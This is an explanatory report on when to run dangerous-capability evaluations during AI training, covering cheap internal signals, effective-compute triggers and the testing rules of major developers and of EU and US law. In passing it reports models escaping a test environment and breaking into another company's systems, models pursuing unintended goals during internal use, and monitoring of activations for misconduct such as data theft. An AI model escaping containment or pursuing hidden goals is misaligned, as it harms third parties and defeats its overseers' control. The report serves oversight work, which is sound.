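# Using cheap internal signals to decide when to run costly capability evaluations during training

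## The decision: when in a training run to stop and test for dangerous capabilities

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, acquires its abilities during training, which lasts weeks or months. Some of those abilities could cause serious harm, such as guiding an amateur through the production of a biological weapon or finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. Developers therefore test their models for dangerous capabilities. A full capability evaluation can take weeks of expert work, so developers can't run one on every version of the model that training produces and have to choose when to test.

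A developer can schedule tests for dangerous capabilities by date or by how much computing the run has used. Alternatively, it can track cheap signals and run the full evaluation when they change. A cheap signal is any measurement that takes few enough resources to repeat often during training, such as the score on a short automated benchmark. An internal signal is a cheap signal that comes from the training process or the model's inner workings rather than from its answers.

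### Training stages and checkpoints

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then makes this text predictor useful. It usually starts with example answers to imitate and pairs of better and worse answers to learn from. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

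Mid-training comes between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and applies it to any phase in between, typically one with more code, mathematics and instructions in the data. Developers use mid-training to build up chosen abilities, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and handling long texts among the usual targets. This makes mid-training an obvious time to look for new capabilities.

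Few developers say how long each stage takes. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives its timetable for training a model with 32 billion weights on up to 1,024 processors.

| Stage of Olmo 3 32B | Material | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text | about 44.5 days |
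| Mid-training | two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each | about 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, with many long documents | about 1 day |
| Post-training | example answers, preference pairs, RL | about 9 days |
| Further RL after the first release | continuation of the best RL run | 21 days |

The training stages that target specific abilities are short, so a developer who read a signal once a week would have missed all of mid-training. The run also branches, so there may be four models to test at day 50 instead of one. The team tried several learning rates in parallel during post-training, and merged the models from parallel mid-training runs into one.

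A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Engineers save checkpoints so they can resume after a crash and compare stages of training. Each one is a complete working model that anyone with the file can run, test or train further. The Olmo team published all of its intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can test a signal on a real training history.

### Loss, activations, probes and circuits

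The cheapest signal of all is the loss, because training computes it anyway. At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(actual token), and perplexity = e^L.

If a checkpoint gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08. The loss is their mean, 1.21, and the perplexity is about 3.4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens. A later checkpoint that gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 has a loss of 0.87 and a perplexity of 2.4.

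*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, and notes that it carries the same information as loss. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the post published the company's own figures. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model under the first ChatGPT, on a set of OpenAI's internal code. If that loss uses the natural logarithm, the perplexity is about 2.7. Such numbers depend on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so a loss means little unless it is compared with another loss measured the same way.

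Loss summarizes everything the model has learned in one number, so measuring anything more specific requires looking inside the model. As the model processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations, which differ from text to text even though the weights are the same.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. It multiplies each activation by a coefficient and adds up the results to get a score. It learns the coefficients from labelled examples, such as questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) caution in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research into the inner workings of neural networks, that probes detect correlations, so a high score does not show that the model uses the information.

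A circuit is a group of network components that together carry out a recognisable computation. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared in a text, then when "Mrs" comes up again, the induction head raises the probability of "Dalloway". Sharkey and colleagues cite work that found a correlation between the formation of induction heads and in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the text of the prompt. If a capability depends on a structure that forms before it, that structure is a precursor, and seeing it form would be a warning that the capability may follow.

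The need for a warning depends on how abruptly capabilities appear. Emergence is the appearance of a capability over a short stretch of training or scale, after a long stretch with almost none. Sharkey and colleagues report evidence that models learn some capabilities in discrete steps or stages, though they also note a dispute about how real the jumps are. Some of the abruptness comes from scoring. If a test gives credit only for perfect answers, the score doesn't rise as a model's answers go from hopeless to nearly right, then jumps when they become fully right. Ettinger and colleagues had this problem with small models that scored no better than chance on many benchmarks. They switched to measuring the probability the models gave to the correct answer, which changes earlier and more smoothly.

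Harm can still arrive suddenly when the learning was gradual, because a synthesis protocol with even one fatal error is useless to an attacker. But gradual learning helps anyone building a trigger for evaluations, since it leaves something to measure before the harm is possible.

### What a full evaluation involves, and why release is too late for it

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a dangerous-capability evaluation has to establish how much closer a model brings a particular person or group to a particular harm, compared with the tools they already have. A benchmark tests only whether the model can do a task. For biological weapons, a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to measure how much the model helps. Novices work through a simulation of the core steps of an attack, some with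 the model and some without, and the evaluators compare the success rates.

The result of a capability test can depend heavily on how much of the task it covers. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants and mid-2025 models, which found no significant effect on completing the multi-stage work. Writing the protocol was evidently at most part of the difficulty. A developer who had seen only the first result would have been much more worried than one who had seen both.

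In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes the name "limit evals" for the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction.

The result also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that evaluators use to bring out the most a model can do. Two teams can test the same checkpoint and get different answers because one gave the model better tools or more time. Fine-tuning (a short round of further training) can also hide capabilities a model already had, and simple changes can bring them back, according to studies cited by Sharkey and colleagues. A poor score from an early checkpoint may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that nobody has drawn it out yet. Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight base model scored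 43.8 on a standard set of mathematics problems, and the version with all the post-training scored 96.2. The scores come from different test suites, so the exact gap means little, but a developer who judged the finished model by its base would have badly underestimated it.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that waiting until training is over to test a model can be too late. Many safety policies centred on testing before release when METR published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), which gives several reasons for starting earlier. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist, and the weights are still worth stealing if the developer then halts training. Employees can misuse a model before its release. A model that pursues unintended goals can do so while its developer is using it internally, or even during training. METR still considers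 testing before release necessary, but not sufficient.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber-offence abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems.

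Training can also continue after release. Another 21 days of RL on Olmo 3 produced a stronger model, released under a new version number, which an evaluation of the first release would not have covered.

### A cheap signal first, a full evaluation when it moves

In the two-stage design, developers measure a signal that takes little compute to measure at every checkpoint, and run a full capability evaluation when it crosses a threshold. They fix this rule, called the trigger, in advance. *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) proposed a similar approach, in which developers would check loss and benchmark scores at shorter and shorter intervals as a run approached the level of the previous best model, and stop automatically at a sudden jump.

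Medical screening works the same way. A clinic gives a quick scan to many people and a biopsy only to those whose scan looks suspicious. Both the clinic and the developer face four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | In training | In screening | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | The trigger fires and the capability appears | Suspicious scan, tumour | A full evaluation, well spent |
| Miss (false negative) | The capability crosses its threshold and the trigger has not fired | Clear scan, tumour | A dangerous model that everyone believes safe |
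| False alarm | The trigger fires and the capability does not appear | Suspicious scan, no tumour | Expert time, and perhaps a paused run |
| Correct silence | The trigger does not fire and the capability does not appear | Clear scan, no tumour | Only the cheap measurement |

Missing a needed evaluation is worse than running an unnecessary one. False alarms waste money, and frequent ones try people's patience, but a miss can leave a dangerous capability undetected, which is what the trigger is meant to prevent. A miss also goes unnoticed by default, because when the trigger doesn't fire, no one runs the evaluation that could expose the mistake. The remedy is to also run full evaluations on a fixed schedule, whether or not the trigger fires.

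In medical screening, lead time is how long before symptoms a scan detects the disease. In training, it is the time between the trigger firing and the capability appearing. A trigger that fires two days after the capability has crossed its threshold is too late, however strong the signal. Suppose a full evaluation takes two weeks. The last RL runs for the first Olmo 3 release took about five days, so if a trigger had fired on the first day, the results would have arrived nine days after the runs ended. Either the trigger has to fire earlier, perhaps in mid-training, or the developer has to pause the run. Pausing delays training, so the developer should decide beforehand whether it is willing to do so.

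A quiet signal justifies delaying the full evaluation only if it is evidence that the dangerous capability is absent. For quick tests of a model's answers, Karnofsky suggests picking tasks that a model would have to manage before it could pass the hard test. Failure on the easier task is then evidence against the dangerous capability, provided the elicitation was good. For internal signals, someone has to show that the capability can't arrive without changing the loss, probe score or circuit being monitored.

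### Present, imminent, or merely changed

Discussions of triggers tend to conflate three questions: whether this checkpoint has the capability, whether the capability is about to appear, and whether the model has changed enough since its last full evaluation to need another. These questions need different evidence, so a signal that is useless for one may work well for another.

The full evaluation is meant to determine whether a model has a capability. A probe might offer a hint, but only if it was built for that capability and checked against models that have it and models that lack it. Predicting whether the capability is about to appear is harder. It requires a precursor or a trend, and past cases in which the capability followed.

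A less ambitious trigger detects when the model has changed enough since its last full evaluation to need another. This requires a measure of how much two checkpoints differ, such as the fall in loss, the gain on a short benchmark, or the growth in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. CSIS recommends a rule of this type, which is to reassess a model after material changes in its performance. Such a trigger can work even if nobody knows what the dangerous capability looks like inside the network or whether it will emerge. Suppose a model scores far below the danger level on a full evaluation on day 30, and by day 40 its loss has fallen enough to set off the trigger, but the new evaluation finds nothing dangerous. This would be a false alarm if the trigger were meant to predict danger, but it correctly detected that the day 30 result was out of date.

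The most achievable use of internal signals is to detect when a model has changed enough since its last full evaluation to need another. Deciding how much change is enough requires an assumption about how much capability can grow for a given amount of change. If the last evaluation left a wide margin below the capability threshold, a large change may be tolerable. If the model nearly crossed that threshold, or if the capability might emerge abruptly, even a small change calls for another evaluation. The amount of change that triggers an evaluation should therefore depend on the last full result, and a single fixed value will be wrong at some point in the run.

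The measure also has to reflect the kinds of change that matter, and pretraining loss does not capture the effects of RL. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, makes this point while calling loss an excellent research tool. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from RL. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), a commentary on Pachocki's figures, finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A change of tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, may distort that comparison somewhat. Even so, a trigger based only on pretraining loss could have missed most of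 the progress of those years.

Better tools and prompting methods can make an old checkpoint more dangerous than it was when it was evaluated, even though its weights haven't changed. No internal signal will change either, so the developer has to treat new elicitation methods as a reason to retest, in addition to the trigger.

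## What safety frameworks and law require about the timing of tests

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer lists the capabilities it considers dangerous, the tests it will run for them, and the protections it will add if a model has them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI, Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026. The companies wrote these documents voluntarily, but California and the European Union have since attached legal duties to them. Anyone who designs a trigger for evaluations therefore has to check it against both the developer's promises and the law.

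Most current safety frameworks and laws call only for some assessment around the time of release and leave the timing of earlier tests largely to the developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all began with a stricter rule, under which they would test again after a fixed amount of additional compute, but all three have dropped it.

### Testing at fixed intervals of compute

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and another every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. As a safety buffer, the tests had to trigger a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly passed could therefore be scaled up fourfold in effective compute before its next test and still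 need 1.5 times as much (6 ÷ 4) to reach that level.

In the December 2023 beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI chose a shorter interval and planned evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled, as well as after any major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. These different thresholds suggest that nobody knew how much compute growth should trigger a new test.

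Anthropic has published the most about how its interval worked in practice. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reviews the first year and lists several shortfalls. One round of evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline because the teams took extra time to improve their elicitation. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques such as sampling several answers and keeping the best. In one domain, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer because the company had no method that could predict it with confidence. Anthropic relied on rough predictions instead and judged the risk minimal, on the grounds that capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

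Anthropic loosened the rule in October 2024, lengthening the interval from three months to six and dropping the fixed buffer. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the three-month interval had pushed teams to evaluate often at the expense of thoroughness, and that the science was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Internal signals that take little compute to measure are supposed to ease this trade-off between frequency and thoroughness.

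Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, contains the last form of the rule, and it is a clear example of a two-stage trigger. Anthropic would first run a preliminary assessment to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed comprehensively. Either of two conditions was enough:

- a gain of 4x or more in effective compute, measured on automated tests in risk-relevant domains
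- six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment. If a model met neither condition and the officer didn't order an assessment, the policy required no further testing.

The comprehensive assessment was a full capability evaluation in which Anthropic had to identify the likely ways a model could cause catastrophe and show that researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker couldn't get enough help from it. Anthropic had to assume that an attacker might steal the weights, so it tested versions without the safety training that makes a model refuse, with at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. It also had to forecast how much the results would improve before the next round. It aimed to finish the assessment and the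 resulting decision within about a month of the trigger.

A fourfold rule can require only one test during a large training run. Suppose a developer trains a model with ten times the effective compute of the last one it fully assessed. The rule requires a test at 4x, which is 40% of the way through the run if compute accumulates steadily. The finished model has 2.5 times the effective compute of the tested checkpoint, which is below the fourfold threshold, so only the six-month limit or the officer's discretion could require another test before release.

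The month allowed for the assessment is also long compared with some training runs, such as Olmo 3's pretraining, which took about six weeks. Version 2.2 did not require training to stop while the evaluators worked, and a month of further training on a large cluster can change a model a good deal, even in frontier runs, which may last longer.

In one situation, version 2.2 did call for stopping a run based on an easily computed signal, without requiring a full evaluation of that model first. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would monitor its other models in pretraining and compare them with that one. It would pause training on any model that reached 1x the first model's effective compute, meaning equal or greater capability, until the security was ready.

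The same policy used an easier test to postpone a harder one. Anthropic would conclude that a model was below both of its thresholds for automated AI research as long as the model couldn't do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once a model could do them, Anthropic would begin testing for the thresholds themselves. This is Karnofsky's idea of testing first for an ability that the model would need before it could reach the dangerous one, and it works only until models pass the easier test. By February 2026, Anthropic reported on its policy page that ruling out the lower threshold had become increasingly difficult and depended on assessments more subjective than it would have liked.

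### What effective compute measures, and how it can mislead

In Anthropic's definition, an increase of K in effective compute is an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the developer would have got by training the baseline model with K times as much compute. Anthropic left the exact method open. One common approach starts from the observation that loss falls along a fairly regular curve as compute C grows:

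L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

E is the loss that would remain however long training went on, and A and α come from fitting the curve to earlier models. If the baseline has loss L₀ and the new checkpoint has loss L₁ on the same text, then

K = [(L₀ − E) / (L₁ − E)]^(1/α).

This calculation is sensitive to small errors in the loss and the exponent. With α = 0.05, a fourfold gain in effective compute corresponds to a fall of just under 7% in the part of the loss above E. An error of 1% in that part changes K by a factor of about 1.2. If the true exponent is 0.04, the same fall in loss means a gain of 5.7x. A checkpoint reported at 3.5x may therefore fall below the fourfold threshold mainly because of the developer's choice of curve.

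Averaging across subjects can also hide a large improvement in one of them. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets related to its thresholds, such as coding and science. In a hypothetical mix that is 10% biology, with the same starting loss and the same curve for every subject, the reducible loss might fall by 20% on biology and by 2% on everything else. The average would then fall by 3.8%, which gives a K of about 2.2. That is too low to fire the trigger, although K for biology alone would be almost 90. Calculating K separately for each dangerous domain and letting the largest value fire the trigger would avoid this problem.

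Post-training improvements also pose a difficulty. Anthropic counted them in calendar time because, as it acknowledged in version 2.2, it had no metric for their effect. Six months is a very coarse unit, since all of Olmo 3's post-training, including the three extra weeks of RL after the first release, took about 30 days. The automated tests in the first condition could in principle have caught a jump from RL, but Anthropic defined the measure as an improvement over a pretrained model and planned to track it in pretraining. Tracking it there would miss most of what set OpenAI's o3 apart from GPT-4o.

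In a footnote, Anthropic let the officer permit less than a 4x increase for models that had only just stayed below a threshold. This is sensible, though it left the most important adjustment to one person's discretion. In the same definition, Anthropic warned that effective compute was an open research question and that the company might replace the measure.

Effective compute can still be a useful sign that an old test result has expired. But a fourfold increase in it has no known, constant relation to an increase in the ability to make a weapon, and if a capability emerges abruptly, any such relation could fail when it is most needed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still lists as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned models that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

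### Anthropic's move from intervals to reports

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the policy no longer includes the fourfold rule. The latest version, 3.4, has been in force since 8 July and was still listed as current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with evaluation results and an overall judgment of risk. The report covers every publicly deployed model, plus internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. The policy also requires a separate analysis between reports when Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. The same applies when Anthropic determines that a model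 in internal use could pose significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks than any model it has publicly analysed, and it then has 30 days to publish the analysis.

The timing of required tests therefore now depends on publication and use. Version 3.4 sets no test date for a model that is still in training and not yet used inside the company. Anthropic may well test such a model anyway, and the August report describes a review before internal deployment. The policy also sets no numerical threshold for "significantly more capable". Under the old rule, an outsider could at least have asked Anthropic for its effective-compute figure, although the company would have calculated it itself.

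Anthropic didn't directly mention the fourfold rule in its reasons for the rewrite. In the policy, it attributed the change to a collective action problem: if one developer pauses to add protections while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. In the post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that the political climate had turned against regulation and that a single company would find the strictest requirements very hard to meet. Another reason in the post bears directly on triggers. Anthropic's models had come to pass most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, so those tests could no longer support a strong argument that the risk was low, but they couldn't show that it was high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that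 stronger models exist by the time they finish.

That is a serious problem for any two-stage design. If every new model passes the quick test, it triggers the slow test every time and can't help anyone decide when to run it. The slow test's results then describe a model that its developer has already surpassed. Internal signals can't make a laboratory trial faster, but they might improve on the quick test if they keep changing after benchmark scores have reached their maximum. Someone would still have to show that those changes track danger.

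Williams and Freund are more concerned that the new version drops an earlier implied commitment to pause training if Anthropic couldn't keep risks acceptable. They think this makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with independent review only in narrow circumstances. On balance, though, they came to favor the rewrite. The old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have required expensive protections or a pause. They prefer an honest account of constraints to a promise that nobody would keep, and they welcome the inclusion of internal models.

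They don't discuss the disappearance of the test interval. It may matter as much as the pause for the timing of tests, because a commitment to stop at dangerous capabilities does little if the developer doesn't have to test for them during the run.

### OpenAI's quick tests and deep dives

OpenAI also dropped its compute interval, for a reason that supports the doubts about effective compute. Advances in reasoning, the company wrote, could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so better models would arrive more often and the tests had to keep up. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, divides testing into two kinds:

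- Scalable Evaluations are automated tests of proxies for a dangerous capability. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached the danger level.
- Deep Dives gather further evidence on whether the model really has crossed it. They can include red-teaming by human experts and laboratory studies.

Every covered model goes through the Scalable Evaluations before deployment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, then reviews the results. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a Deep Dive. Whether this more resource-intensive test is run therefore depends on scores from less intensive ones, rather than on internal signals, and people make the final decision.

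Requirements for testing during training are much more limited. OpenAI will select "an appropriate checkpoint during development" if its forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, but its framework gives no rule for choosing the checkpoint. The framework also covers small updates that bring unexpectedly significant increases in capability, but OpenAI can notice these increases only if it already measures capability often enough. Measuring a signal that takes little compute at every checkpoint would fill that gap.

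OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and says it monitors new techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed. Anthropic's former six-month rule for retesting served the same purpose.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. Like the first, it requires a suite of scalable evaluations before deployment. It says that low scores on some of these evaluations can help rule out a new capability level, but high scores on them can't establish that a model has reached one.

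Separately from the full assessment, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter-touch evaluations at trigger points. It names two triggers, the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. Neither is a compute level or a stage of training. For its most capable models under EU law, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update each model's risk report.

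OpenAI's later statements focus more on training. In August 2026, after preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet its highest threshold for cyber capability, the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover both training and deployment. The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. The company is still writing the framework to put this into practice. If it adopts the rule, it would have to produce safety evidence during training, well before release.

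### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind has likewise replaced its original testing interval. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, calls for an assessment after post-training runs of whether capabilities have changed materially. This puts a check at the stage where effective compute is the weakest guide to capability. The assessment only needs to determine whether the last result is out of date, which is what internal signals are best suited to detect.

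The framework's other tool is a set of lightweight early warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold. Google DeepMind sets that threshold below the "critical capability level" at which a model becomes dangerous, so that the alert leaves time to respond. Anthropic's sixfold buffer had the same purpose, but its margin was in compute, so evaluators had to predict how capability would grow. With an alert threshold, the margin is in the test score, which evaluators can observe directly. But if a model's score can rise by more than the margin from one test to the next, the model can become dangerous before any test triggers an alert, so developers have to choose the margin and the test frequency together.

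### The European Code of Practice

European law comes closest to requiring that a signal measured during training trigger an evaluation. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or of learning that it will. This duty to notify arises before the model is finished, but the threshold only determines which models the rules cover and doesn't set a date for any test.

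The testing rules are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory's framework must describe and justify the trigger points at which it will run lighter-touch evaluations over the model's whole lifecycle. Measure 1.2 commits it to running them, and suggests that trigger points might be defined by:

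- time, training compute or stage of development
- who has access to the model
- how much compute the model may use when it answers
- its affordances, meaning the tools and permissions it has

These evaluations can be simple and automated, and needn't meet the Code's standards of rigour for full evaluations. Depending on the results, the signatory must broaden or deepen its assessment, or carry out a full one. Signatories must also carry out a full assessment before placing a model on the market, whatever the results of the lighter tests, and again if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the case for the model's safety has been materially undermined.

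Developers of the most capable models on the market must also update their reports at least every six months. According to OpenAI's summary of the exceptions, no update is needed if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model will follow in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code's criteria.

The Code doesn't specify how many trigger points to use or how far apart they should be, so a developer could satisfy the wording with a handful of automated benchmarks at widely spaced stages. The main constraint is that the developer has to justify its choice in a document that regulators can read. OpenAI's public document says it "may" run such tests, which looks weaker than the Code's commitment to run them. However, that document only summarizes the framework OpenAI keeps for the EU, so the full text may be firmer.

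### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that covers how they set capability thresholds and assess whether a model has reached them. They must also publish a report summarising their catastrophic risk assessments before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model.

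SB 53 doesn't set a schedule for tests during training. Its closest requirement is that a large developer send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer has communicated to the state. The requirement doesn't specify how many assessments a developer must make or at which checkpoints.

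Under the law, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and each violation can cost up to $1 million. If a company's framework says it will run a full evaluation when some signal crosses a threshold, that promise becomes enforceable. Outsiders then have a reason to trust the published trigger, but lawyers also have a reason to keep it vague, which may partly explain words such as "appropriate" and "may".

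New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Later amendments brought it close to California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Both deadlines apply only after an incident, and neither law sets an interval for capability tests during training.

### Whether an internal signal could replace a scheduled test

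| Text | What sets off a test or report | What follows | During training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (no longer in force) | 4x effective compute, six months of fine-tuning and elicitation, or the officer's discretion | Comprehensive assessment, ideally within about a month | Yes |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Every 3–6 months; release of a significantly more capable model; an internal model with significantly greater risks | Risk Report, or an analysis of the one model | No fixed test |
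| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Planned deployment; forecast of severe risk during development | Scalable Evaluations, then a Deep Dive on request | Only if forecasts justify it |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Deployment; an updated model; reason to believe the risk has changed | Scalable evaluations, or optional lighter-touch ones | Possible, no fixed point |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Post-training runs; scores above an alert threshold | Assessment of material capability change; closer examination after an alert | After post-training runs |
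| EU Code of Practice | The developer's own trigger points; placing the model on the market | Lighter-touch evaluation that can escalate; full assessment | Yes, at points the developer chooses |
| California, SB 53 | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model; quarterly for internal use | Public report; summary to the state | No fixed test |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Close to California's | Close to California's | No fixed test |

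These triggers are based on compute, time, stage of development, benchmark scores, deployment and, very often, someone's judgment that a model has changed. None uses a probe or circuit. Among internal signals, loss is a partial exception, since Anthropic's plan to track effective compute on chosen datasets during pretraining would most naturally have used it, and OpenAI's proposal to limit capability by perplexity revives the idea.

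Developers do examine model internals for other purposes. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy mentions mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, among its planned checks on how its models are inclined to behave. OpenAI runs classifiers on its models' activations at every token they produce during RL training and evaluations that involve tools, and passes suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. This is a two-stage trigger built on an internal signal, but OpenAI uses it to detect misconduct such as data theft, not to schedule capability tests.

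The European and Californian rules don't forbid a developer from using a probe score or a circuit score to trigger evaluations. The trigger points listed in the Code are examples, so a signatory could add another, provided it describes and justifies the choice. Even if the score never triggers an evaluation, the full assessment is still required before a model goes on the European market, and California's report is still due at deployment.

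Developers have more freedom over the timing of earlier tests. But if a developer has committed in its framework to run an evaluation at a certain date or compute level, skipping it because a probe did not trigger it would break that commitment and, in California, could break the law. The developer could change the framework first, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. In Europe it would also have to justify the new trigger point to the regulator. Treating the probe reading itself as the lighter-touch evaluation would be even harder to defend, since the Code was written with tests of the model in mind. It would be safer to use the signal to trigger a short behavioural test.

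An internal signal that shows little change might save a developer work only on the EU's six-monthly update, which the developer can skip if it can show that capabilities haven't materially changed. The signal could be only part of that evidence, because no internal signal detects gains from better prompting or new tools.

If a developer continues RL on a model that it already sells in Europe and its own trigger detects a large change, that reading could be reasonable grounds to believe that the old safety case no longer holds. The Code then requires a new assessment, so a developer that installs a trigger should expect to have to act on it.

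## What a full evaluation costs and how often to run one

Acting on a trigger means paying for a full capability evaluation. Developers rarely publish what one costs, but evaluators and benchmark builders have published enough prices to estimate the cost of each part. Running automated tests on a model usually costs thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Human work costs more, up to $1.9m for one laboratory trial, and delaying a training run can cost even more. These prices largely determine how often a developer should evaluate on a fixed schedule, and how much it gains from a trigger that lets it evaluate less often.

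### Computing for agent tasks

Many tests for dangerous capabilities are agent tasks, in which the model works towards a goal over many steps, running commands and correcting its mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that one attempt at a hacking task with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) analysed five attempts at each of 71 such tasks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. At $10 an attempt, that would come to about $3,550 per model.

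AISI also runs a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a cost of roughly $85 per run for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so the usual ten runs cost about $850.

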